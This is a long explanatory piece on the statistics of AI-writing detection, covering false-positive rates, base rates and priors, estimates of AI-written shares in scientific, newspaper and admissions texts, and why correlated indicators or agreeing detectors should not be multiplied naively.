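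The figure of 750 wrong flags assumes that people wrote all 75,000 papers. If an AI wrote 1% of them, a detector with a TPR of 90% would flag 675 AI papers and about 743 human ones. If an AI wrote 10%, it would flag 6,750 AI papers and 675 human ones. The number of students wrongly flagged hardly changes, but the share of flags that are wrong falls from 52% to 9%. The number matters to a university deciding whether to screen everyone, and the share matters to a panel judging one flagged paper. Concluding from the 750 that a flag is not evidence would be the defence attorney's fallacy, since even if an AI wrote only 1% of the papers, a flag raises the probability that a given paper is AI-written from 1% to 48%.

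Shortly before Turnitin's launch, Bruff calculated in *The Paradox of the False Positive* that an FPR of 1% would mean about three wrong flags among one teacher's 300 honest assignments. The teacher may feel obliged to investigate each one. A test with no wrong flags gives only limited reassurance. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do) cites a study that found no wrong flags in 160 genuine student assignments. By the 3/n rule, the true FPR could still be nearly 2%, which would mean about 1,400 wrong flags among Vanderbilt's papers.

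### Testing one person many times

A student may write 40 essays during a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays and its errors are independent, the chance that an honest student gets at least one wrong flag is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

An LR of 90 would then greatly overstate the case against the student, because it applies to an essay that someone singled out before testing. Suppose instead that the question is whether an AI wrote one of the 40 essays, without specifying which, and exactly one is flagged. The probability of that result is about 63% if an AI wrote one essay and 27% if it wrote none, so the LR is only about 2.3.

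If the errors are not independent, fewer students are wrongly flagged, but some are flagged repeatedly. In an invented example, a detector wrongly flags 30% of essays by the 2% of students who write in a certain style, and 0.4% of essays by everyone else. The average is still about 1%. Over 40 essays, only 15% of the other students get any flag, while each student in the small group can expect about 12. A panel that assumes independence would see these innocent students as the most likely to be guilty.

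Evidence for this kind of clustering varies with the detector. In the 2023 test of seven detectors on English-test essays, the average false positive rate was 61.3% and all seven flagged 18 of the 91 essays, according to Schnell. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most. The 18 essays had unusually predictable wording. In total, 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector, so a teacher who kept trying detectors until one gave a flag could have accused almost everyone.

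GPTZero, a newer detector, did much better. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, each with about five essays. They treated any flag on an application from before ChatGPT as an error. On its loosest setting, GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays, and 6.4% of applicants had at least one wrong flag. Independent errors would have given about 6.8%, so there was little sign that errors clustered by applicant, at least across five essays sent together.

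Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that false positives will inevitably cluster on certain students to some extent. If a student's natural writing is nearly indistinguishable from AI output, a detector must treat the two nearly alike. In Garland's example, a detector is at most 5 percentage points more likely to flag AI text than these students' own writing, so one that catches 80% of AI texts must flag at least 75% of their honest work. If they make up 10% of students, the average FPR is at least 7.5%. The reasoning is sound, but nobody has measured the 10%, as Garland acknowledges. The admissions data suggest that the group is much smaller among those applicants. GPTZero's strictest label wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of their essays in any year before ChatGPT. If it catches 80% of AI essays, no more than about 0.4% of the applicants could write that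 much like an AI.

### Which prior fits one person

The prior should be the base rate of the specific act alleged. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026*, report that 94% of 1,054 British undergraduates used generative AI to help with assessed work, but only 12% put AI-generated text directly into it. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* reports that 25% generated text and edited it before submission. The 94% includes students who asked a chatbot to explain a concept, so it is a poor prior for whether a chatbot wrote a particular essay. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which tests for sustained copying from an AI assistant, uses priors of 1% and 5% and warns against basing priors for such copying on broader rates of AI use.

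Surveys also usually measure the share of people who use AI, while an accusation usually concerns one text. If 12% of students submit AI text but each does so in only a quarter of their essays, the prior for an essay is 3%. A flag with an LR of 90 then gives a posterior probability of 74%, compared with 92% from a prior of 12%. In the admissions study, GPTZero's strictest label marked at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of the 2025 applicants, but it marked only 29% of the essays.

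The most defensible base rate is the one for the same task under the same rules. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) reports that 28% of 49 respondents to an anonymous survey admitted AI plagiarism. This figure is better than a national one for judging a student on the same course, although only about half of the class responded and some may have hidden their use. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) argues that the same score should cause different levels of concern in a closed-book assessment and in a marketing document.

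The panel can then adjust the prior using the student's own record, if it contains firmer evidence than old detector flags. A proven earlier violation may raise the prior, but several earlier flags may only mean that the detector tends to misclassify this student's writing. Work written under supervision is more useful, because the panel can use it to estimate the student's personal FPR. If the detector flagged 3 of 10 supervised essays, the best estimate of that rate is 30%, and a new flag has an LR of about 3. That flag would raise a prior of 10% to 25%, compared with 91% using the general FPR of 1%.

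A 50% prior assumes that about 15 students in a class of 30 cheated, though some people prefer it because it favours neither side. With that prior, the prosecutor's fallacy causes little error, because an FPR of 1% really does give a posterior of about 99%. A detector's score may also assume a 50% prior without this being stated. Schnell points out that a score calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts need not be a correct probability in a class where AI essays are rare. If such a score is 98%, its odds are 49 to 1, and since the prior odds were even, its LR is 49. In a class with a 5% prior, the same score gives a posterior of about 72%. A panel that can't agree on a prior can calculate the posterior for a low and a high one and see whether its decision changes.

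### Group rates and fairness

Isley and colleagues found that 69% of international applicants had at least one essay flagged as AI-written, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. They found no sign that the detector made more errors on international applicants, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in AI use. Should a panel therefore start with a higher prior for an international applicant?

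The objection is that this would hold honest applicants responsible for what others in their group did. If the standard of proof were "more likely than not", the 69% alone would be enough to find every international applicant guilty before anyone read an essay. Courts have resisted the same reasoning. Thompson and Schumann give the example of a person hit by an unidentified bus on a route where one company runs 90% of the buses. American courts almost always refuse to accept that share as proof that the company's bus was responsible, although most admit figures on how common a matching blood type is.

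Nobody can judge the probability that a writer used AI without some group rate. A panel that ignores the prior in effect assumes another one, often 50%, and a realistic class-wide rate usually protects the accused. The false positive rate is also a group rate, and ignoring a writer's first language when estimating it could harm honest second-language writers.

A panel can respect both arguments by using group information differently for the prior and the FPR. For the prior, it can use one rate for everyone who had the same task and the same rules. For the FPR, it can use people who write like the accused, because that rate measures how the detector treats honest work. Using one prior for everyone gives up some accuracy, but not much when the evidence is strong. With the two rates above as priors, an LR of 90 gives 99.5% for an international applicant and 98.3% for a domestic one. An LR of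 3 gives 87% and 65%, so nationality could decide the case when the evidence from the essay was weak. A panel should also require strong evidence from the case itself, however high the prior.

### Higher priors in 2026

The base-rate objection was strongest in 2023, when fewer students used AI. The share of British undergraduates who put AI text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. The admissions data show how much difference a high rate can make, even without an exact prior. Wrong flags cannot exceed the FPR multiplied by the number of essays, so the share of flags that are wrong is at most:

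FPR / share of essays flagged = 0.3% / 29.4% ≈ 1%

If GPTZero's FPR had not risen since 2022, at least 99% of its strict flags in the 2025 cycle were therefore right. The FPR may have risen, because people now pick up wording habits from chatbots, but even at 1%, about 97% of the flags would be right. A flag counts as right here whether an AI wrote the essay or rewrote an applicant's draft, since GPTZero's label covers both.

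A high prior also makes a clean result less reassuring. With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 1% and a prior of 50%, about 9% of the essays that the detector passes are AI-generated. The prior has not risen everywhere, though. It may still be very low for an essay written by hand in a supervised room. For a text published before chatbots were available, such as Janelle Shane's 2019 book, it is so close to zero that even a very confident flag is almost certainly an error.

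## Estimating how much text is written by AI

The base rates in the previous section came largely from surveys, and respondents may not admit what they do. Researchers can also estimate the share of AI text in a collection from the texts themselves, using signs too weak to judge any single text.

Suppose a word appears in 30% of AI-written reports and 10% of human-written ones. Its LR is 3, so finding it in one report raises a prior of 20% to only 43%. But its frequency across a collection can be used to estimate how much of the collection AI wrote. If 14% of the reports contain the word, AI wrote about 20% of them, because 14% is a fifth of the way from 10% to 30%. With 100 reports, the margin of error is 34 percentage points either way. With 10,000 reports, it shrinks to about 3.4 points, because random variation between reports averages out. An error that always runs in the same direction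 does not average out, but an analyst who knows its size can subtract it.

### Subtracting the known errors

Let s be the true share of AI texts in a collection and f the share that a detector flags. Some flags fall on AI texts and the others on human texts:

f = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR

Solving for s gives the correction:

s = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a detector with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 80% flags 3% of a collection, the estimated share written by AI is (3% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or about 2.5%. If it flags 1%, the estimate is zero, since it would flag that many even if people had written every text. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

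The estimate is only as good as the FPR. The table keeps the TPR at 80% and varies the FPR for two collections.

| FPR | Estimate if the detector flags 3% | Estimate if it flags 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 49.7% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 49.4% |
| 2% | 1.3% | 48.7% |
| 3% | 0% | 48.1% |

If the true FPR is one percentage point higher than assumed, the low estimate halves and the high one barely changes. Such errors are easy to make, since an FPR of 1% based on 3 wrong flags in 300 human texts could really be 2.9%, which would reduce the low estimate from 2.5% to almost zero. An error in the TPR changes both estimates by the same proportion. If the detector catches only 60% of AI texts, the low estimate rises to 3.4% and the high one to 66%.

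### Mixing human and AI word frequencies

Some methods estimate how much text is written by AI without using a detector to classify individual texts. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed one for peer reviews of papers submitted to a conference. They collected human-written reviews from 2018 to 2022 for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and created a second collection by giving a language model papers and the reviewing instructions and having it write reviews. They then counted how often each adjective occurred in the sentences of each collection.

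These counts give the probability of any sentence x if a person wrote it, P(x), and if an AI wrote it, Q(x). If an AI wrote a share α of the sentences in a new collection, the probability of a sentence drawn from it is:

(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

The method tries different values of α and keeps the one that makes the whole collection most probable. With a single word, this gives the same answer as the correction above. With hundreds of adjectives, each contributes according to how strongly its rates differ. For example, "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to occur in a sentence from the 2024 ICLR reviews as in one from earlier reviews.

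The calculation treats adjectives as independent, which they are not, so Liang and colleagues tested it on mixtures of known composition. They combined human reviews from before ChatGPT with AI-written reviews, which made up 0% to 25% of each mixture. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the truth for ICLR and within 2.4 points for two other conferences. The best detector they tried was off by up to 6.2 points on the ICLR mixtures.

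For real reviews, the estimate at ICLR rose from 1.6% of sentences before ChatGPT to 10.6% afterwards, and at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, from 1.9% to 9.1%. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, had the highest figure, 16.9%, but no earlier reviews for comparison. Reviews for the Nature journals showed no significant rise. Having ChatGPT correct typing errors and grammar barely changed the estimate, but text that it expanded from a reviewer's outline counted almost entirely as AI-written. The 10.6% may therefore include many sentences from reviewers who had their own opinions and used ChatGPT to phrase them.

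*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The estimates for September 2024 were 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts, 8.9% in the Nature journals and 7.7% in mathematics. ChatGPT came out on the last day of November 2022, so the estimates for that month, which were 2.4%, 3.4% and 2.5%, are almost entirely error. They equal about a tenth of the September 2024 estimate for computer science but more than a third of the one for the Nature journals.

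The method also needs a collection of AI text that resembles what people really produce, and nobody knows which models and prompts they use. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) notes that two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 18% and 35%. The human collection can also bias the estimate. If researchers in one country already wrote somewhat like a chatbot, a benchmark pooled from all countries would count some of their ordinary prose as AI text. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this by estimating the share of AI text in each country and field twice, once against a pooled benchmark and once against the group's own earlier writing. It includes papers from 2021 as a placebo, since their true share is practically zero.

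### Counting excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) estimates AI use without needing a collection of AI-written text. It adapts the method statisticians used to estimate the pandemic's death toll, which compared deaths with the number expected from earlier years. From 15.1 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, the paper calculates the share that contained each word in each year. It then extends a line through the 2021 and 2022 figures to get the share expected in 2024. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If people's own use of the word had kept to its trend, an AI must have processed at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts. The true share would be higher, because many AI-processed abstracts do not contain "potential".

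A set of words gives a better lower bound than a single word. The share of 2024 abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that an AI had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. An abstract with five of the words counts only once, so the method does not require the words to be independent. To check whether such jumps are normal, they also looked at earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one point. Words such as "pandemic" did so from 2020, but those words were nearly all about a topic, while the 2024 words were nearly all stylistic.

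Holzwarth and colleagues turned the lower bound into an estimate. Let q be the observed share of texts with a marker word, p the share expected from people alone, and r the share among texts that an AI wrote or edited. Then:

AI share = (q − p) / (r − p)

This is the same correction as for a detector, with p as the FPR and r as the TPR. We can't observe r, but it cannot exceed 100%, so the AI share is at least (q − p) / (1 − p). In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%, so the AI share was at least 17/67, or 25%. If the set of words is large enough that almost every AI-edited text contains at least one of them, r is close to 100% and the lower bound is close to the true share.

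Across 1,194,287 biomedical papers, this gave an estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers involved AI in December 2025. The 89% counts every paper that used AI at all, even if only to edit a few paragraphs. Among random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections.

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) applied several estimation methods to the same 398,296 Korean abstracts and got very different results. For the first eight months of 2026, the best single word gave a lower bound of 16.1%, a set of words gave 33.0%, and the formula of Holzwarth and colleagues gave 72.1%. Lee chose the set using half of the journals and measured it on the other half, so that words selected because of chance fluctuations would not inflate the estimate. In years before ChatGPT, when the estimate should have been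 zero, the set gave between −0.8 and 2.9 points. The 2026 figure is far outside that range, so there is little doubt that something changed, but it is harder to determine how much of the change is due to AI. When Lee kept only the words that three language models all classified as style, 14.7 of the 33.0 points remained, although some of the discarded words may also have been AI markers.

### American newspapers

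If a detector's FPR is low enough, researchers can estimate how much text is AI-generated by running it on every document. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, for a total of 9.1% with some AI use. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so their checks on the detector deserve attention. They also compared its labels with those of a rival detector.

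The most useful check used opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Pangram flagged 5 of the 5,029 pieces published before December 2022, a false positive rate of 0.10% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.23%). It flagged 0.1% of the pieces from 2022 and 3.4% of those from 2025. Subtracting the false positive rate leaves zero for 2022 and at least 3.3% for 2025.

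Subtracting the FPR in the same way brings the 9.1% for newspapers in general no lower than 8.9%, even at the upper end of the interval. This assumes that the detector errs as rarely on local news as on opinion pieces in national papers, which the check did not test. Still, the FPR on local news would have to be about 90 times as high to explain the whole 9.1%. Error matters more for ordinary news in the three national papers, where Pangram flagged only 0.71% of articles. Subtracting the FPR there leaves 0.6%, or 0.5% at the upper end of the interval.

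AI use also varied widely around the average. It appeared in 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3% of articles in smaller papers. Among articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, the share was 31.0%. Machine translation might have caused false flags in these articles, so the researchers had a model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Pangram's scores fell on average, which suggests that translation hides AI use more often than it makes human writing look AI-generated.

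*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) reports a higher figure with the same detector. The study put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, and Pangram classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. This is a fair measure of what these tools direct users to read, but a poor measure of the web as a whole, because the tools select which pages to cite.

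### Admissions essays

For the master's programme applications, Isley and colleagues could measure the FPR on the same kind of essay, written before ChatGPT was available. They ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from all six admissions cycles. Using GPTZero's strictest label, they estimated that 9.0% of essays were AI-written in 2023, 21.9% in 2024 and 29.4% in 2025. The programme forbade AI use in all three years.

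Both detectors also have a "mixed" label for essays that are partly human and partly AI. The table's last column is the share after subtracting the 2022 rate as the FPR and assuming a TPR of 100%, so it is the smallest share consistent with the flags.

| Label that counts as AI use | Essays flagged, 2022 | Essays flagged, 2025 | Smallest share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI", high confidence | 0.3% | 29.4% | 29.2% |
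| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.6% | 53.7% | 52.9% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.1% | 23.2% | 23.1% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 2.8% | 34.5% | 32.6% |

False positives hardly affect any of these figures. The definition of AI use matters far more and can even reverse the trend. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of essays Pangram labelled "AI" rose from 17.8% to 23.2%, while the share labelled either "AI" or "mixed" fell from 40.7% to 34.5%. Applicants may have moved from partly to wholly generated essays, or essays with a little AI text may have become harder to recognise.

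Error rates can also change for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Pangram's broader label wrongly flagged 1.4% of essays in 2020 and 2.8% in 2022. Correcting the 2022 figure with the 2020 rate would have given an estimate that AI wrote about 1.4% of essays that year, when it wrote practically none. The labels also depended on how the files were prepared. When the researchers removed headings, essay questions and leftover formatting, 865 essays, more than 2% of the total, went from being labeled AI to non-AI.

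### When human writing changes

All these estimates compare new texts with what people wrote before ChatGPT. If people have since picked up its phrasing, word counts overstate AI use. In the earlier example of "these", the observed rate was 50% and the expected human rate was 33%, which gave a lower bound of 25%. If the human rate had risen to 38%, the lower bound would be 12/62, or 19%. The old trend becomes a less reliable guide each year. Detectors have the same problem, since a rise in their false positive rate would be hard to notice now that few new texts are certain to be free of AI.

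Holzwarth and colleagues accept that their result depends on the old trend, but expect changes in human vocabulary to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct AI editing. They cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents used AI to help with writing. This is only loose support, because the survey did not measure the share of papers written with AI help. Lee's Korean abstracts offer a more direct test. If authors were picking up fashionable words one at a time, the new words would mix freely with the old ones. But in 2026, only 7.3% of abstracts with one of the rising words also contained a plain verb for "look at", compared with 12.7% of abstracts without one. Whole abstracts seem to have changed style at once, as they would if an AI had rewritten them, though an author who had adopted the entire style could produce the same pattern.

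Authors who avoid well-known chatbot words such as "delve", or delete them from a chatbot's draft, lower the estimates. Kobak and colleagues found a lower bound of about 5% for Britain and 20% for South Korea, but they suggest that native speakers may be better at spotting and removing unnatural words, so part of the gap could reflect editing skill.

### From a share to a single text

Even an accurate share is not enough to identify which texts AI wrote. If AI helped write 68% of the December 2025 abstracts, and 33% of purely human abstracts contain "these", then about 58% of the AI-assisted ones must contain it to produce the observed 50% overall. The word's LR is 58/33, or about 1.8. An abstract with "these" has a 79% probability of AI help and one without it 57%, so the word helps to estimate the share but barely distinguishes AI-assisted abstracts from human ones. The share is more useful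 as a prior, and for an article in a large national newspaper, the 1.7% figure is a better prior than the 9.1% figure.

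## Why related indicators cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the likelihood ratios (LRs) of several signs is correct only if the signs are conditionally independent. The general rule for two signs, E₁ and E₂, holds whether or not they are related:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁ and H)

so LR = LR₁ × (LR of E₂ among texts that already show E₁)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of chatbot essays and 20% of student essays use long words, and that the same percentages lack contractions. Each sign has an LR of 3, and multiplying them gives 9. But students who use long words also tend to avoid contractions. If 80% of the chatbot essays with long words lack contractions, and 60% of the student essays with long words do, the second sign has an LR of only 80/60, or about 1.33, once the first is known. Together the two signs have an LR of 3 × 80/60, or 4.

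As Good stressed, the indicators need to be independent within the human essays and within the chatbot essays, but they need not be independent when the two groups are combined. In the combined set, any two useful signs of AI will tend to occur together because both are more common in the chatbot essays, and this association does not make it wrong to multiply them.

### People v. Collins

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with blond hair, one of them mentioning a ponytail, and a Black man with a beard and mustache who drove her away in a yellow car. The police arrested a married couple, Malcolm and Janet Collins. Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen the driver, so the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, by which the probabilities of independent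 events multiply. The prosecutor supplied the probabilities himself:

| Characteristic | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a mustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

The product is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his figures conservative and suggested the real chance was more like one in a billion. The jury convicted both defendants, but in *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court reversed Malcolm's conviction. Janet had not appealed.

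The court found that the prosecution had offered no evidence for any of the six figures. The instructor had testified that he could not assign a probability to a yellow car. The prosecution had also not shown that the characteristics were independent, which the instructor acknowledged the rule required. Most men with beards also have mustaches, so multiplying 1/10 by 1/4 makes the combination look rarer than it is. If every bearded man had a mustache, the mustache would add nothing, and the product would be 1 in 3 million. Squaring the SIDS rate in Sally Clark's trial was the same mistake of treating related events as independent.

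Even if the figure of 1 in 12 million had been correct, it would not have identified the Collinses, as the court explained in an appendix. Among 12 million random couples, one would match on average. The probability of no match is 36.8%, of exactly one match 36.8%, and of more than one 26.4%. The witnesses had seen one matching couple, so there was at least one, and the probability of another is 26.4 / 63.2, or about 42%. If the figure were 1 in 3 million, four couples would match on average, and the probability of another would rise to about 93%.

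In *People v. Soto* (1999), the court allowed prosecutors to multiply probabilities for DNA matches using the unmodified product rule, because population geneticists generally accept it for that purpose. Whether multiplication is justified depends on what is known about the particular indicators.

### Why signs of AI writing occur together

Signs of AI writing often occur together, as beards and mustaches do. Someone who writes fluent, formal English is likely to use longer words, fewer contractions and more uniform sentences, and to make fewer errors. Genre has a similar effect, since grant applications call for promotional language, headings and lists whether a person or an AI writes them. Microsoft Word can automatically insert both curly quotation marks and em dashes.

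A change in word choice alone could move several detectors' scores together. In the 2023 test of seven detectors on English-test essays, the researchers also had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary. Schnell notes that the detectors then scored the essays as more human.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts and on versions rewritten by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, both detectors gave higher scores to texts with more long words and more academic vocabulary, with correlations of about 0.30 to 0.35. These correlations pool original and rewritten abstracts, so they do not isolate the effect on human writing. Both detectors also flagged original abstracts most often in theology (26.6% for Pangram, 15.2% for GPTZero) and least often in chemistry (2.1% and 1.1%).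 Some of these authors may have used AI, but the same pattern would appear if both detectors responded to the vocabulary of theology.

Editing software is a shared cause that the study could test more directly. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The researchers then gave Gemini only the abstract and asked it to improve the prose. Separately, they had Gemini write a new abstract from the article. The table gives the share of edited and new abstracts that the detectors flagged.

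| Detector | Gemini wrote the abstract | Gemini polished the author's abstract | LR of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.4% | 64.4% | 1.5 |
| GPTZero | 84.3% | 37.6% | 2.2 |

If the question is whether an AI wrote the abstract or only polished it, multiplying the likelihood ratios (LRs) of a GPTZero flag and a Pangram flag gives only 3.4. If Pangram also flagged every polished abstract that GPTZero flagged, the correct LR is about 2.2, no higher than for GPTZero's flag alone. The same two flags are strong evidence against the possibility that the writer used no AI. The polishing went beyond correcting grammar, so a simple spelling checker would probably cause fewer flags.

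Detectors can also be related because of how they work. Many measure the same thing, how predictable the text is, and others were trained on similar labelled examples. In *FIBER*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on 32,000 texts, half of them human. Eleven of the 14 relied on statistics from pretrained language models. A majority vote of all 14 was right 60.4% of the time, while the best single detector was right 61.8%. Shared errors are one likely reason the vote did not help, although weak detectors outvoting better ones would have the same effect.

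Shared templates can also cause related errors. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on more than five million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and counted any flag on a page collected before 2022 as false. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the sites' templates triggered them. Ten flagged pages from one such site are therefore much weaker evidence than ten from different sites. Many posts from one account raise the same problem.

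### How large the error can be

A simple case shows how much multiplying can overstate the evidence. Suppose there are n numerical indicators, such as average word length and the share of long sentences, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) among human texts and another among AI texts, with the same spread in both. Suppose also that every pair of indicators has the same correlation, ρ, within both groups. The indicators are scaled so that each has a variance of 1 within each group and its AI mean is d above its human mean.

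Since all the indicators are equally informative and equally correlated, only their sum, S, matters. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the natural logarithm of the LR is:

ln LR = (difference between the means / variance) × (S − midpoint between the means)

The means of S differ by n × d, whatever the correlation. If the indicators are independent, the variance of S is n. If they are correlated, each indicator also varies with the n − 1 others, and the variance is:

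n + n(n − 1)ρ = n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Multiplying the separate LRs amounts to using a variance of n. The log LR it gives is therefore too large by the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ:

correct log LR = multiplied log LR / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Suppose ten indicators have a multiplied LR of 1,000 and ρ is 0.3. The apparent weight of evidence is log₁₀(1,000), or 3. Dividing it by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, to correct for the correlation gives 0.81, which is an LR of about 6.5. With a prior of 20%, the multiplied LR gives a 99.6% probability that an AI wrote the text, while the corrected LR gives 62%.

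Adding more indicators of the same kind helps very little. Dividing n by the factor gives the equivalent number of independent indicators. The table assumes each indicator has an LR of 2 and ρ is 0.3.

| Indicators | Worth this many independent ones | Multiplied LR | Correct LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 32 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | about 1,000 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 3.0 | about 1 million | 7.9 |
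| 100 | 3.3 | about 10³⁰ | 9.6 |

However many indicators the analyst adds, together they provide no more evidence than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between indicators. The limit is 10 independent indicators at a correlation of 0.1, 3.3 at 0.3, and 2 at 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, the LR in this example can't exceed about 10.

The correction applies to evidence for a human author as well as evidence for AI. If multiplying the likelihood ratios of ten correlated signs gives 1/1,000 in favour of a human author, the corrected figure is about 1/6.5.

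Real indicators are rarely this regular. Some pairs are near duplicates and others are barely related, and the correlation may differ between human and AI texts, in which case the formula is only a rough guide. It still shows how much the result depends on ρ. In the ten-indicator example, it gives an LR of about 38 if ρ is 0.1 and about 3.5 if ρ is 0.5. An analyst who knows only that ρ lies in that range should not report the LR of 1,000 that comes from multiplying.

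### When a combination is worth more

Dependence can also add information. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of chatbot essays and 50% of student essays have polished prose, and that 40% of each misread the set text, so misreading alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. Students who write well usually read well too, so only 8% of student essays are both polished and mistaken, compared with 36% of chatbot essays. The combination therefore has a likelihood ratio of 36/8, or 4.5, while multiplying the two separate ratios gives 1.8.

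Both this case and the overcounting above follow from one formula. For each group of texts, let C be the share that show both signs divided by the product of the two separate shares. C is 1 if the signs are independent, more than 1 if they tend to occur together, and less than 1 if they tend not to. Then:

correct LR = LR₁ × LR₂ × (C among AI texts / C among human texts)

Polish and misreading have a C of 1 among chatbot essays and 0.4 among student essays, so the correct LR is 2.5 times the product of their separate LRs. Long words and missing contractions, in the earlier example, have a C of 1.33 among chatbot essays and 3 among student essays, so the correct LR is 4, not the 9 that multiplying gives. Multiplying overstates the evidence that a text is AI-generated when the signs are more strongly linked in human texts than in AI texts.

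### Agreement is not independence

People often treat agreement between two detectors as confirmation. In their study of American newspapers, Russell and colleagues checked Pangram against GPTZero on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. They counted GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI.

| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
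| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

The two agreed on 882 articles, or 88.2%. Some agreement would arise by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts it. Pangram's labels were split evenly, so a rival labelling articles at random would agree with it half the time:

kappa = (88.2% − 50%) / (100% − 50%) = 0.764

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.764 is high, but nobody knew who had written the articles, so it can't show how often both detectors were wrong about the same article. Two good detectors will agree most of the time because both are usually right.

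Suppose two hypothetical detectors each have a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, and are tested on equal numbers of human and AI texts. Their misses on AI texts are independent. In one version of the example, their false positives are also independent. In the other, both detectors always wrongly flag the same human texts.

| | Independent false flags | Identical false flags |
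|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Human texts that both flag | 0.01% | 1% |
| LR of a double flag | 8,100 | 81 |

Agreement and kappa are nearly the same in both versions, but a double flag provides evidence 100 times as strong in one as in the other. The newspaper result is compatible with both versions.

The 108 articles that only Pangram flagged are also ambiguous because they could be Pangram's false positives or GPTZero's misses. Russell and colleagues think the likely reason is that the detectors treat mixed text differently. The abstracts also suggest misses, since GPTZero missed about 15% of those Gemini had written from the article and Pangram missed under 3%.

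Low agreement can be just as misleading. On the original and rewritten abstracts, Karr and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.50 to 0.54 between Pangram and GPTZero. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 originals from before ChatGPT, so all the disagreement in that older group was over rewritten abstracts that one caught and the other missed. When the researchers ran the texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detectors, kappa fell to about 0.2 and each detector missed more than 96% of the AI rewrites. Two negative results are therefore almost no evidence that a person wrote a text if it may have been humanized.

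### Measuring shared errors

To find out whether two detectors wrongly flag the same human texts, an analyst can run both on one set of human texts, such as work from before ChatGPT or from supervised exams, and compare the number that both flag with the number expected if their errors were independent. Repeating this on known AI texts gives the other half of the formula for C.

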